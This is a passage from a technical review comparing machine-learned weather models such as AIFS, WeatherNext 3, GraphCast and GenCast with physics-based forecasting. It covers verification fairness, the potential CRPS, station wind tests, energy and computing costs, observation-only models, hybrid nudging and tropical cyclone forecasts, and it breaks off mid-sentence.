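AIFS Single v2 improved most in the stratosphere, where v1 was weak. It gained about three days of skill over v1 at 50 and 100 hPa, and its medium-range errors in wave height were around 10% smaller than those of IFS Cycle 50r1 (ECMWF). In December 2026 ECMWF introduced AIFS-SUBS, experimental AIFS forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

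Upgrading the analysis can also distort a comparison between two versions of the same model. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* compares 2 m temperature forecasts for early 2026. AIFS Single v2, started from and scored against Cycle 50r1 analyses, looked worse in places than v1.1, started from and scored against Cycle 49r1 analyses, especially over Arctic sea ice. This comparison changed both the model and the analysis treated as truth. When ECMWF started both versions from the 50r1 analysis and scored both against it, v2 was better.

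Most published comparisons, including the 5 to 15% figure, predate the upgrade. On the day of the upgrade, ECMWF also stopped its experimental runs of Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which had all started from ECMWF analyses, so outside groups lost a convenient reference.

In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) ran Google's newest model in real time against AIFS ENS v2 from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 extends FGN and takes in images from geostationary satellites as well as the analysis. Its CRPS for upper-air variables was about 10% lower on average than that of AIFS ENS v2 in the first week.

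Six weeks is a short sample, and WeatherNext 3 had access to later observations than AIFS ENS. A WeatherNext 3 forecast labelled midnight uses satellite images up to 05:00, while the analysis that AIFS ENS starts from includes observations only up to 03:00. For surface variables, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues attribute part of WeatherNext 3's lead to the data they chose as truth and to the interpolation needed to score the coarser AIFS ENS on a 0.1° grid. WeatherNext 3 still scored better on most variables after they allowed for these two effects.

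In a separate test on 2024, WeatherNext 3 improved on FGN by roughly 5% for upper-air variables. This is equivalent to about six hours of lead time, gained in little more than a year. The historical rate of improvement is one day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year.

### The same start and a suitable truth

A fair comparison starts the learned model and HRES from the same analysis, because ERA5 includes later observations that give a model started from it an advantage over HRES.

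Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, measured the effect of initial conditions with paired forecasts for 2020. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each had one set of forecasts started from ERA5 and one from the operational IFS analysis. When verified against ERA5, the forecasts started from ERA5 scored better, most clearly for GraphCast's 2 m temperature on day one. When verified against the IFS analysis, neither starting point was consistently better. This is probably because ERA5's extra observations improve a forecast, but a forecast scores worse from the first hour if it starts from a different analysis than the one used to verify it.

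Many studies therefore score each model against the analysis it started from. This looks adequate for average scores. Gneiting and colleagues compared such scores for the two versions of each model over 30 combinations of model, variable and lead time. On a skill scale from 0 to 1, 29 pairs differed by at most 0.018, and the remaining pair, for Pangu-Weather's 2 m temperature on day one, differed by 0.022.

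The choice of reference data matters more when comparing different kinds of model. At early lead times, AIFS ENS can score worse than IFS ENS when both are verified against the IFS analysis, but Lang and Magnusson found no such deficit against weather station and balloon observations. The analysis uses short IFS forecasts as its first guess, so it may share some of the IFS's errors, which could explain the difference.

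The measured improvement varies most for rain, depending on the data used to score the forecasts. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues scored one set of WeatherNext 3 forecasts against three rainfall records. At early lead times, WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS than FGN and IFS ENS by up to 60% against a satellite product, up to 30% against US radar and up to 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product is not an independent check, since the model also trained on it. The gauges are independent, but they are unevenly spread over the globe.

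Rankings for extremes can also depend on the data used as truth. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored forecasts at 5,778 stations, where the learned ensembles still outperformed the IFS.

### The potential CRPS

Even with the same initial conditions and verification data, RMSE favours GraphCast's averaged forecast over a single physical run such as HRES. Weather services also rarely issue model output without first correcting it statistically, so a comparison of raw forecasts can favour a model that has already learned the correction.

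Gneiting and colleagues apply the same correction to every model. Take one grid point, one variable and one lead time, with past forecasts x₁ to xₙ and the values y₁ to yₙ that followed. The method turns each single forecast into a probability distribution F, and chooses the distributions that minimise

(1/n) Σ CRPS(F_i, y_i)

under one condition: if x_i ≤ x_j, then every quantile of F_i must be no higher than the same quantile of F_j. In other words, a higher forecast may never lead to a lower distribution. The smallest average CRPS that this condition allows is the potential CRPS.

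Suppose a model forecast 10, 12, 14 and 16 °C on four days, and the temperatures were 11, 15, 13 and 18 °C. The calculation goes threshold by threshold:

1. For 13 °C, mark each day 1 if the temperature was at or below the threshold and 0 if it was above. In order of the forecasts, the marks are 1, 0, 1, 0.
2. As forecasts rise, the probability of staying at or below 13 °C may not rise. The step from 0 to 1 between the second and third days breaks this rule, so both days get the average, 0.5. The probabilities are now 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.
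3. Repeat for the other observed temperatures, 11, 15 and 18 °C. None of them breaks the rule.

The first day's distribution then puts all its probability on 11 °C, and the last day's puts it all on 18 °C. The two middle days each get 13 °C or 15 °C with equal probability, and each has a CRPS of 0.5 °C. The potential CRPS is the average over the four days, 0.25 °C. A forecaster who ignored the model and gave all four observed temperatures equal probability every day would score 1.44 °C. With only four days, the fit greatly overstates the model's skill. Gneiting and colleagues used about 730 forecasts for each grid point.

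Potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so shrinking them towards the average no longer improves the score. It would still be 0.25 °C if the model had been 5 °C too warm every day, or had shrunk every forecast halfway towards the average.

Gneiting and colleagues compared four forecasts of 10,000 simulated outcomes. The forecasts carried the same information in different forms, among them the mean, the median and the 90th percentile. Their RMSE ranged from 7.58 to 12.46, but the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

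They then applied it to WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020, using the IFS analysis both to initialise the forecasts and to verify them. GraphCast was best for sea-level pressure, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind, but HRES was better for temperature. On the first WeatherBench data, from 2017 and 2018, the method ranked the physics-based models far ahead of the simple neural networks of that time, so it does not inherently favour learned models.

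When GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 instead, the rankings for pressure and wind generally stayed the same, but the ranking for 2 m temperature depended on the choice of ground truth. At very many grid points, the temperature differences from HRES were also too small to be statistically significant. HRES therefore compares better on temperature than the target counts suggest.

Biegert and colleagues added FuXi to the comparison, along with a version of the score that counts only thresholds beyond a chosen extreme value. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, and the ranking changed little as the threshold rose.

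Potential CRPS fits its correction to the same data that it scores, which makes the result slightly optimistic, but a real ensemble has information that a single forecast lacks. The two effects seem to balance fairly well. The potential CRPS of HRES was close to the actual CRPS of IFS ENS at individual grid points, though a little too low on day one and too high on days seven and ten.

The score does not penalize a large constant bias, so it can mislead users who rely on raw model output. It also does not measure whether the wind, pressure and temperature in a forecast are physically consistent with each other.

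### Wind at 9,246 weather stations

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tested operational 50-member forecasts of 10 m wind speed from IFS ENS and the first AIFS ENS against measurements at 9,246 stations worldwide. The forecasts covered 1 July to 30 November 2025. They used the first 60 days to fit corrections, so the scores cover 13 September to 30 November.

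The raw IFS forecasts were better than those of AIFS ENS at every lead time from 1 to 15 days. The CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse, and the absolute error of its median was about 3% worse. Kocsis and Baran suggest that this is partly because the IFS grid has a spacing of 9 km, compared with about 30 km for AIFS. A finer grid follows coasts, hills and valleys more closely.

Neither raw ensemble beat a simple forecast consisting of the last 50 wind measurements at the same station. A model predicts the average wind over a grid cell, which may differ from the wind at a station behind a wood or on an exposed ridge. Both ensembles were also overconfident.

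Statistical correction removes much of this. One of the two methods replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution cut off at zero, whose centre μ and spread σ depend on the ensemble mean f̄ and variance S²:

μ = a + b² f̄ and σ² = c² + d² S²

The four coefficients come from the previous 60 days at the same station. At a sheltered station, the fit might give a = 0.5 and b² = 0.6, which turns an ensemble mean of 8 m/s into 5.3 m/s.

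After this correction, both systems beat the simple forecast up to day 11, and most of the gap between them closed. The IFS was still significantly better up to day 4 and again on day 15. AIFS was slightly but not significantly ahead from day 5 to day 12. Much of the IFS's lead before correction therefore came from errors that a few coefficients per station can remove.

Other evidence on wind is mixed. ECMWF's advisory committee found that AIFS forecast 10 m wind better than the IFS, especially over Europe, with larger gains over flat terrain. In tests for February to September 2024, the research version of AIFS ENS outperformed the IFS at stations in the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes but did worse in the southern mid-latitudes. In all three regions, Kocsis and Baran found the IFS significantly better at more stations. They used a shorter season and different stations, and a global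 average depends on where the stations are. Both systems have since been upgraded.

### The Indian monsoon, and models that learn from stations

India is a harder test for models trained on ERA5, because ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from there. *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) evaluates seven learned models started from ERA5: FourCastNet, its spherical successor, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, AIFS and GenCast. It scores their forecasts for 2022 against both ERA5 and 458 Indian weather stations. Errors in surface temperature and wind were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5.

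This shows that scores against ERA5 understate the errors a user on the ground would notice, but not that a physics-based model would have done better. Part of the extra error comes from comparing a grid cell with a single point, a problem that also affects the IFS.

Among the learned models, AIFS and Aurora were best for temperature, FourCastNet and GraphCast for the west–east wind, and AIFS for the north–south wind. However, FourCastNet became unstable after nine or ten days, starting at the poles.

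Gupta and colleagues compared rainfall forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast with gauge measurements. The models' one-day forecasts followed the national total closely through the season, with a slight wet bias that may partly reflect gauges catching too little rain. By region, the models forecast weak rain too often and moderate to strong rain too rarely. GraphCast was the most accurate one day ahead. At longer lead times, AIFS was better in 2024 but GraphCast was better at most of them in 2022, so two seasons are not enough to rank them.

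WeatherNext 3 trains directly on weather station observations to reduce local error. A separate output layer predicts 2 m temperature and humidity for any location, using that location's exact height. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested the model on airport stations from that group. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than IFS ENS's and up to 30% lower than FGN's.

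The comparison somewhat favors WeatherNext 3, which learned from thousands of stations how local temperature differs from the grid value, whereas IFS ENS was corrected only for the difference in height between grid and station. The wind results of Kocsis and Baran suggest that a full statistical correction would recover part of that 40%, but at a location without measurements, it would have to use coefficients from other stations.

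## Computing cost, and what learned models still need from physics-based systems

Developers train a learned model once, users run it for every forecast, and physics-based systems produce most of its training data and starting states. All three take computing power, but the best-known savings apply only to running a forecast.

### Running a forecast

*Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) collects published running times for several systems. The table combines these with figures from the developers of Aurora and AIFS. For FourCastNet, it gives only a ratio, taken from *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026).

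| System | Forecast | Grid spacing | Hardware | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FourCastNet | Single | 0.25° | GPUs | About 10,000 times faster than the IFS |
| Pangu-Weather | 5 days, in daily steps | 0.25° | One V100 GPU | 7 s |
| GraphCast | 10 days | 0.25° | One TPU v4 | Under 1 min |
| GenCast | 15 days, one member | 0.25° | One TPU v5 | About 8 min |
| Aurora | 5 days, air pollution | 0.4° | One A100 GPU | About 2 min |
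| AIFS ENS | 15 days, one member | About 30 km | One A100 GPU | About 4 min |
| IFS | 15 days, one member | 9 km | 64 servers with 128 processor cores each | About 46 min, or 52 with writing the output |

The chips differ in age and the forecasts in length, so the table allows only rough comparisons. A 50-member GenCast ensemble takes about 400 minutes of chip time, or eight minutes when spread across 50 chips.

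Learned models normally calculate with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports that using 16-bit numbers instead takes only a fraction of the computing, with negligible loss of skill.

### What "1,000 times less energy" compares

When AIFS became operational, ECMWF (2025) announced that it used about 1,000 times less energy than the IFS to make a forecast. Kocsis and Baran report that AIFS is also ten times faster. The energy saving is larger than the speedup because the IFS runs on 64 servers and AIFS needs only one GPU.

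Colfescu and colleagues found no published energy measurements for any operational weather system, physical or learned, so only an estimate can test the claim. They estimate energy use by multiplying the hardware's rated power by an assumed utilisation of 70% and by the running time. For AIFS, which runs for four minutes on a 400 W GPU, this gives about 0.02 kWh. If each IFS server draws about 500 W, 64 of them use about 25 kWh in 46 minutes. That is roughly 1,300 times as much as AIFS, so ECMWF's figure is plausible.

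However, the IFS computes far more values than AIFS. The IFS has a 9 km grid and 137 levels, and takes more than 2,000 time steps to reach day 15. AIFS had a 28 km grid and 13 pressure levels when ECMWF made the claim, and takes 60 steps. The IFS therefore computes about ten times as many columns, ten times as many levels and over 30 times as many steps, or more than 3,000 times as many values. By this estimate, AIFS uses more energy per value than the IFS, but saves energy overall because it computes far fewer values. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* also attributes much of the difference in computing requirements between learned and physics-based models to the learned models' coarser grids and longer steps.

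The energy saving is still real, because a physics-based model would become unstable with six-hour steps and lose accuracy on a 28 km grid. AIFS has lower errors than the IFS for most variables despite its coarse grid. But AIFS, which uses a thousandth of the energy, does not provide the IFS's level of detail for a user who needs the wind in a narrow valley.

Part of the gap also comes from hardware. Colfescu and colleagues cite tests in which ICON, a physics-based model that several European weather services run, was 5.5 times faster on GPUs than on conventional processors.

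### What "50,000 times faster" compares

Bodnar and colleagues report that Aurora makes air-pollution forecasts roughly 50,000 times faster than CAMS, which adds chemistry to the IFS. This ratio must count the combined time of all the processors that CAMS uses, not the time a user waits for a forecast. Aurora needs 1.1 seconds per forecast hour, so a five-day forecast takes 120 × 1.1 = 132 seconds. If CAMS users had to wait 50,000 times as long, they would wait 76 days.

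Ratios of this kind depend heavily on the unit. Based on the timings in the table, the ratio between the IFS and AIFS is 12 in waiting time, about 740 in server time and about 94,000 in processor-core time.

Bodnar and colleagues took their figure for the computing the IFS needs from a 2018 ECMWF document, so their factor also depends on the computer and grid described there. They say the IFS needs about ten times as much computing when it includes chemistry, because CAMS solves hundreds of equations for chemical reactions. Aurora forecasts its eight pollutants with much less computing because it skips those reactions, but it does not replace everything CAMS produces.

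### Training once

Aurora's pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100 GPUs:

32 GPUs × 2.5 weeks × 168 hours ≈ 13,400 GPU-hours

The computing time used for pretraining would produce about 367,000 five-day air-quality forecasts, enough for four a day for 250 years. The method of Colfescu and colleagues gives an estimate of about 3,800 kWh for pretraining and about 0.01 kWh for each forecast. Fine-tuning for air pollution takes additional computing time and energy.

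Developing a model takes more computing than its final training run. Bodnar and colleagues pretrained the full-size model on several mixes of data to compare them. If every run took as long as the final one, each extra mix used another 13,400 GPU-hours.

Colfescu and colleagues estimated the energy use of three other models, spreading the training energy over one year of four forecasts a day, or 1,460 forecasts. Keisler's 2022 model is an early graph network with a 1° grid.

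| Model | Training hardware and time | Training energy | Training energy per forecast in the first year | Energy to run one 5-day forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keisler | One A100, 5.5 days | 37 kWh | 0.025 kWh | 0.00006 kWh |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4, 4 weeks | 2,900 kWh | 2.0 kWh | 0.0011 kWh |
| Pangu-Weather | 192 V100s, 16 days for each of 4 networks | 62,000 kWh | 42 kWh | 0.0004 kWh |

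Training makes up more than 99% of each model's total energy use. Including it also changes the ranking, because Pangu-Weather uses less than half as much energy per forecast as GraphCast but took over 20 times as much to train. The figures for running the models are lower bounds, since they leave out memory, cooling and the host computer.

Under the 500 W assumption above, a five-day IFS forecast uses about 8 kWh. In its first year, a service making only four single forecasts a day would use about a quarter as much energy with GraphCast as with the IFS, and about five times as much with Pangu-Weather, including training. Fifty-member ensembles would spread the training energy over 50 times as many forecasts, and both models would then use far less than the IFS. Colfescu and colleagues cite an independent estimate that a physics-based model uses between 21 and 1,273 times as much energy as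 the learned ones over a year of operation, also including training.

*Diffusion-LAM* (2025) gives a lower figure for the energy used to train FourCastNet, about as much as one 10-day physics-based forecast with 50 members uses. It also notes that using less computing per forecast does not necessarily reduce total energy use, because a weather service may run a larger ensemble instead.

### Data and starting states

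Producing ERA5 is the largest computation that comparisons leave out. ECMWF ran its assimilation system for every 12-hour window since 1940, more than 60,000 in all. Many learned models and thousands of other users share the result, so the whole computation should not be attributed to any one model. Colfescu and colleagues recommend dividing such computation among the users without counting it twice. They add that physics-based models also require one-off work for development and tuning.

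AIFS still relies on a physics-based system to compute its starting states. Every AIFS forecast begins from the analysis that 4D-Var produces, and 4D-Var needs a short IFS forecast as its first guess. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, call this a "hard dependency". A weather service saves energy only when a learned forecast replaces a physical one, and ECMWF still runs the full IFS forecast beside AIFS, so AIFS currently adds a little to ECMWF's energy use.

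Dependence on physics-based systems for starting states can also cause errors. After ECMWF introduced a new IFS cycle, AIFS Single began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff named "Rain Pox". Pinnington traces the fault to soil moisture, which the new cycle had changed in the starting state. AIFS had learned a false relation in which wet soil produced rain. ECMWF corrected the starting states and retrained AIFS with a smaller loss weight on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores. Errors in soil moisture can affect a physics-based model too, but its equations limit how soil can influence rain.

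A more systematic test is to withhold one type of observation, produce new analyses without it and rerun the forecasts. In ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments*, withholding either balloon, aircraft and station data or satellite radiances usually degraded AIFS forecasts more than IFS forecasts. In the tropical troposphere, the percentage increase in error was up to twice as large for AIFS as for the IFS. ECMWF suggests this may be because the altered analyses look less like AIFS's training data. The extra degradation was still smaller than AIFS's usual lead over the IFS.

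Better starting conditions may also improve forecasts more than better models would. WeatherBench 2 cites a roughly equal split of the potential gains between the two, but Boucher and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop talk by the meteorologist George Craig, who expected one to two days of extra lead time from better models and four to five days from better starting conditions. Models that train on ERA5 and start from the IFS analysis can mostly achieve only the gains from better modelling. The assimilation behind ERA5 used less than 5% of the available observations, which is one reason to let a network learn directly from observations.

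### Forecasting from observations alone

ECMWF's project for this purpose is called AI Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP), and its main model is GraphDOP. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes a network that uses no analysis or reanalysis, either as input or as a training target. Its training task is to predict the next 12 hours of measurements from the previous 12 hours, in four stages:

1. An encoder attaches each measurement, such as a balloon temperature or a satellite radiance, to the nearest point of an internal grid with a spacing of about 1°.
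2. A transformer advances this internal state in steps of three hours.
3. A decoder predicts what each instrument will measure, at the true time and place of the measurement. The loss compares the prediction with the actual reading.
4. For longer forecasts, the predicted measurements become the next input.

GraphDOP's encoder plays the role of data assimilation, and its decoder plays the role of the observation operators in 4D-Var. The model can also forecast a variable in places where nobody measures it. To predict a radiance over the open Pacific, it has to learn how radiance relates to wind and temperature, and it can then output wind at any point.

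*AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphDOP with the IFS for June 2022, checking both against direct measurements. In the northern mid-latitudes, GraphDOP's error for 2 m temperature started at 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the IFS, and stayed lower until day four. Its 10 m wind forecasts were better out to day ten. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS's errors grew more slowly.

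Several features of the test favoured GraphDOP. Boucher and colleagues scored the raw output of the IFS on grids coarser than its own 9 km grid. GraphDOP had trained on station measurements, so it had learned how conditions at a station differ from those around it. A simple statistical correction can remove much of the error these differences cause in IFS forecasts. The test also covered only one summer month, and GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter. Boucher and colleagues attribute this partly to winter weather being harder to predict and partly to missing observations, such as snow measurements.

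By April 2026 a prototype ran every day and delivered its forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrived. A real-time system must handle failed instruments and new satellites that were not in its training data. GraphDOP also uses quality-control tools that ECMWF built for 4D-Var, so it still depends partly on the older system.

Aardvark, an end-to-end model from a group led by the University of Cambridge, also starts from observations, though its training used ERA5. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) turned it into an ensemble, which lowered the RMSE of its mean forecast by 11% on average. The ensemble's CRPS was still 71% worse than that of IFS ENS on day one and 9 to 17% worse by day ten. The gap was largest for sea-level pressure and 500 hPa height. Balloons, aircraft and satellites that measure the bending of radio signals constrain these quantities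 in the operational system. The deficit on day one suggests that most of the problem comes from Aardvark's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.

Regional forecasts may be easier for models trained only on observations. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports that one such model, Microsoft's ObsCast, is competitive with operational NWP at high resolution. But according to the same paper, end-to-end models of this kind generally trail operational NWP by a significant margin.

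Observation-trained models could also greatly reduce the computing needed for reanalyses. ECMWF's AIFS-DOP reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 in a single working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. It has a grid spacing of about 112 km and gives one state every six hours, compared with 31 km and hourly states for ERA5. Its errors in upper-level wind were close to ERA5's at the same resolution, but its reconstruction was too humid in dry regions and smoother at small scales. ECMWF still regards ERA5 and the coming ERA6 as the foundation for training learned models.

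### Steering a physical model with a learned one

Hybrid systems use a learned model to improve a physics-based forecast. One approach, called spectral nudging, pulls only the large scales of the physical model towards the learned forecast, because learned models are strongest on the large-scale flow and physical models keep their fine detail.

Canada's weather service first tried this by nudging its global model GEM toward GraphCast's forecasts. It nudged temperature and wind between 850 and 250 hPa, for waves longer than about 2,250 km. The hybrid gained up to 34 hours of lead time over GEM alone and kept GEM's realistic small-scale structure.

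Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, did the same with the IFS and AIFS. They added one term to the IFS equations for temperature and rotation of the wind:

∂X/∂t = (usual IFS terms) − f · g · (X_IFS − X_AIFS) / τ

X is the strength of one large-scale wave, and τ is 12 hours. The factor f rises from near zero to one during the first half-day, because the unaltered IFS is better at the start. The factor g switches the term off above the troposphere, where AIFS is weaker. At full strength, each 7.5-minute time step removes about 1% of the difference between the two models. This correction is weak enough for the IFS to develop its own fronts and storms within the large-scale flow. The term does not directly correct waves shorter than 2,000 km.

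The learned forecast came from a version of AIFS with all 137 IFS levels but a coarse grid of about 120 km, which is fine enough for such long waves. Polichtchouk and colleagues trained it on rollouts of at most 36 hours, because the usual 72 hours weakened even the large waves.

In daily 10-day forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, the hybrid gained 12 to 18 hours of lead time outside the tropics and up to a day and a half within them. For storm Amy, which hit Scotland in October 2025, the operational AIFS underestimated the strongest winds 114 hours ahead, while the hybrid kept the IFS's sharp detail and placed the storm more accurately. This kind of hybrid improves skill, but nudging increases the computing an IFS run needs by about 13%. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends the method to ensembles.

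### Feeding a regional model

A learned model can also supply the boundary conditions for a regional physics-based model. *Improvement of disastrous extreme precipitation forecasting in North China* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the floods of 29 July to 1 August 2023 by running the regional model WRF once with boundary conditions from Pangu-Weather and once with those from GFS, the US global physics-based model.

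The threat score is the number of places where a forecast event occurred, divided by the number where it was forecast, occurred, or both. For rainfall above 400 mm, the version with Pangu-Weather reached a score of 0.1 up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days for the version with GFS. At a score of 0.1, forecast and actual rainfall both exceeded 400 mm in one of every ten places where either did. That can be a useful early warning for a region, but it can't show which valley will flood.

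Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain, so WRF produced all the forecast rain. The gain must have come from a better large-scale flow at the edges of WRF's domain. The result is based mainly on one flood. GFS is also generally less accurate than the IFS, so the gain might have been smaller in a comparison with a WRF run that used IFS data at its edges.

### Correcting the output

The oldest and most common hybrid method statistically corrects a physical model's output without changing the model. Messori and colleagues found consistent gains from this across many kinds of extreme weather. For example, if an ensemble has often forecast a 40% chance of a warm fortnight, and 55% of those fortnights were warm, the correction raises its next 40% forecast toward 55%.

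Correcting forecasts is especially valuable at three to six weeks, where the predictable signal is small and a model's systematic errors can hide it. ECMWF runs a live contest for such forecasts, the AI Weather Quest, and has counted more than 60 models in development for it. Messori and colleagues describe an entry that corrected both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its learned model, AIFS, then combined them. In the 2025 contest, this hybrid was the best for every variable and lead time, ahead of six operational centres and AIFS. The correction improved the large majority of forecasts from both systems.

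A learned component can also replace one computationally demanding part of a physical model. Messori and colleagues cite a neural network in the Korean operational model that computes radiation up to 2,000 times faster than the original scheme, without significantly worse forecasts of rain or temperature. The rest of the model runs at its old speed, so the whole forecast speeds up much less, but a weather service could use the time saved to run a finer grid.

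## Tropical cyclones, heavy rain and other extremes within past experience

Ordinary weather dominates average scores, so the lead that learned models hold over the IFS might not extend to hurricanes and floods. Messori and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies that directly compare learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes, and kept 73 of the 646 papers they found. They separate extremes with precedents in the training data from records that exceed anything in it. A heatwave in the hottest 1 to 5% of days may have many analogues in several decades of ERA5. On events of this kind, learned models are competitive with NWP, but by a smaller margin than on average scores, and the result depends on what the forecast has to get right:

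| Event | Learned models usually better | Physics-based models usually better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat and cold | Tropics, summer heat, short to medium range | High latitudes, many land areas at longer lead times |
| Strong wind | Errors at grid points in some regions | Peak winds in storms, strength of jets |
| Heavy rain | Location of the heaviest rain, especially with high-resolution models | Extreme amounts, compared with learned models that give a single forecast |
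| Atmospheric rivers | Moisture transport at grid points, location | Detection, size and strength |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |
| Events more than two weeks ahead | Longer lead times | Shorter lead times, cold waves, unusual weather patterns |

### Heat, cold and the cost of a false alarm

The evidence is most systematic for temperature extremes. In one near-operational comparison that Messori and colleagues describe, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had lower errors than HRES on these extremes at short lead times but higher errors after five to seven days. They did best in the tropics and worst at high latitudes and on the eastern sides of ocean basins. The area weights in the loss, which favour the tropics, may contribute to this regional pattern.

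Studies of the same event can reach different conclusions. One study of the February 2021 Texas freeze found that Aurora matched GFS, the US global model, one day ahead but did increasingly worse out to day seven. Another found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES at several lead times. The two studies used different learned models and baselines, so both results can be right.

Choosing cases by their outcome also distorts the comparison. A model that forecast a severe freeze every week would do very well in a study of the Texas storm alone, because its false alarms would fall outside the study. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

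Even with a fair sample, which model is better can depend on the user. Suppose a grower pays C to protect a crop against frost and loses L if frost strikes an unprotected crop. In a season with 10 frosts, forecast A warns of 8 and gives 8 false alarms, while forecast B warns of 6 and gives 2. Following A costs 16C + 2L and following B costs 8C + 4L, so A is cheaper if protection costs less than a quarter of the loss. In a study of temperature and wind extremes, HRES caught more of the events, so it was more valuable where protection was cheap, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms, so it was more valuable where protection was expensive.

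Most of these comparisons use learned models that produce a single forecast. The evidence on learned ensembles is more limited but favourable. GenCast had higher Brier skill scores than IFS ENS for extreme heat, extreme cold and high winds, though its developers made that comparison.

### Where a cyclone goes

Large-scale winds steer tropical cyclones, and learned models forecast those winds well. GraphCast, GenCast, FuXi and Aurora generally beat HRES, IFS ENS or official forecasts on cyclone tracks. These comparisons mostly measured the error of a single track or of the ensemble's average track. When ensemble members split into two groups, the average track can run between them, where no member predicts the storm will go.

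Chalumeau and colleagues therefore scored the whole ensemble. They took 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength (64 knots, or 33 m/s) and started a 15-day forecast for each one 12 hours before its first recorded wind speed. A tracking program found the storm in each member's weather maps. The positions x₁ to x_M of the M members that contained the storm then gave a probability density for every point on the map:

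p(x) = (1/M) Σ K(x − x_m)

K is a smooth function that peaks at each member's position, so the density p is high where many members are close together. The score is the average of −log p(y) over the lead times, where y is the storm's observed position. A lower score means the ensemble gave more probability to the observed positions.

The models were tested on storms from different years because they had been trained on different periods. GenCast and FourCastNet 3, trained only on ERA5, were tested on the storms of 2021 to 2023. FGN and the operational version of GenCast, both fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, were tested on those of 2025.

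| Storms | Ensemble | Track score | Members with a detected storm | Storms on which it beat IFS ENS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 13.31 | 75% | 68% |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 13.39 | 74% | 58% |
| 2021–2023 | IFS ENS | 13.49 | 72% | – |
| 2025 | FGN | 12.13 | 79% | About 90% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational | 12.55 | 78% | 78% |
| 2025 | IFS ENS | 13.06 | 66% | – |

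The score is logarithmic, so FGN's lead of 0.93 over IFS ENS means FGN's forecast density at the observed position was typically about 2.5 times as high. GenCast's lead of 0.18 in the earlier years corresponds to a factor of 1.2.

The 90% comes from 41 storms. Chalumeau and colleagues left out the other 12 of 2025 because too few members of at least one ensemble contained them. The score also ignores members without a storm, and IFS ENS lost the storm more often than the learned models in 2025. That difference could come from the particular storms, the forecasts or the tracking program. Every test case was a real cyclone, so the benchmark does not measure how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms. It is also unclear how far the result generalises. TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, used different models, seasons and scoring rules, and found that the US physics-based ensemble, GEFS,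 beat the learned ensembles it tested on the CRPS for tracks one to five days ahead.

FGN also placed the strong winds and low pressures around the storm more accurately. Chalumeau and colleagues marked the areas with the strongest winds and lowest pressures in each forecast, using percentiles of that model's own values as thresholds so that a model with uniformly weak winds would not be penalized. FGN's areas matched those in HRES-fc0 best at nearly all lead times, followed by GenCast's and then those of IFS ENS.

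### Why the storms are too weak

FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest 10 m winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS ENS stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0 on average. A model can have a good CRPS and still underestimate peak winds. In the 2021–2023 test, GenCast's CRPS in the areas around cyclones was 3 to 5% better than FourCastNet 3's over most lead times, but for about the first six days its peak winds were further below ERA5's than FourCastNet 3's were.

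Learned models forecast cyclone winds that are too weak partly because they train on ERA5, in which even severe cyclones have only moderate winds. Scoring the forecasts against ERA5 conceals this error because ERA5's winds are weak in the same way. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which the ranking of FuXi and HRES on cyclone intensity could reverse depending on whether the forecasts were scored against ERA5 or best-track data. FuXi was worse than HRES against best-track data.

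FGN and GenCast were fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, which has stronger storms than ERA5, but the winds and central pressures in their 2025 forecasts remained closer to ERA5's distribution than to HRES-fc0's. The models had learned how wind and pressure vary together, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast against −0.88 in HRES-fc0, but their storms covered a weaker range of both. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the ERA5 training still influences the models. They caution that the resemblance does not prove this, and they had no version of either model with different early training to compare.

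An experiment at ECMWF tested another cause, training on rollouts. Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, trained three networks much like AIFS Single and scored them on the cyclones of 2022 to 2024 against best-track data:

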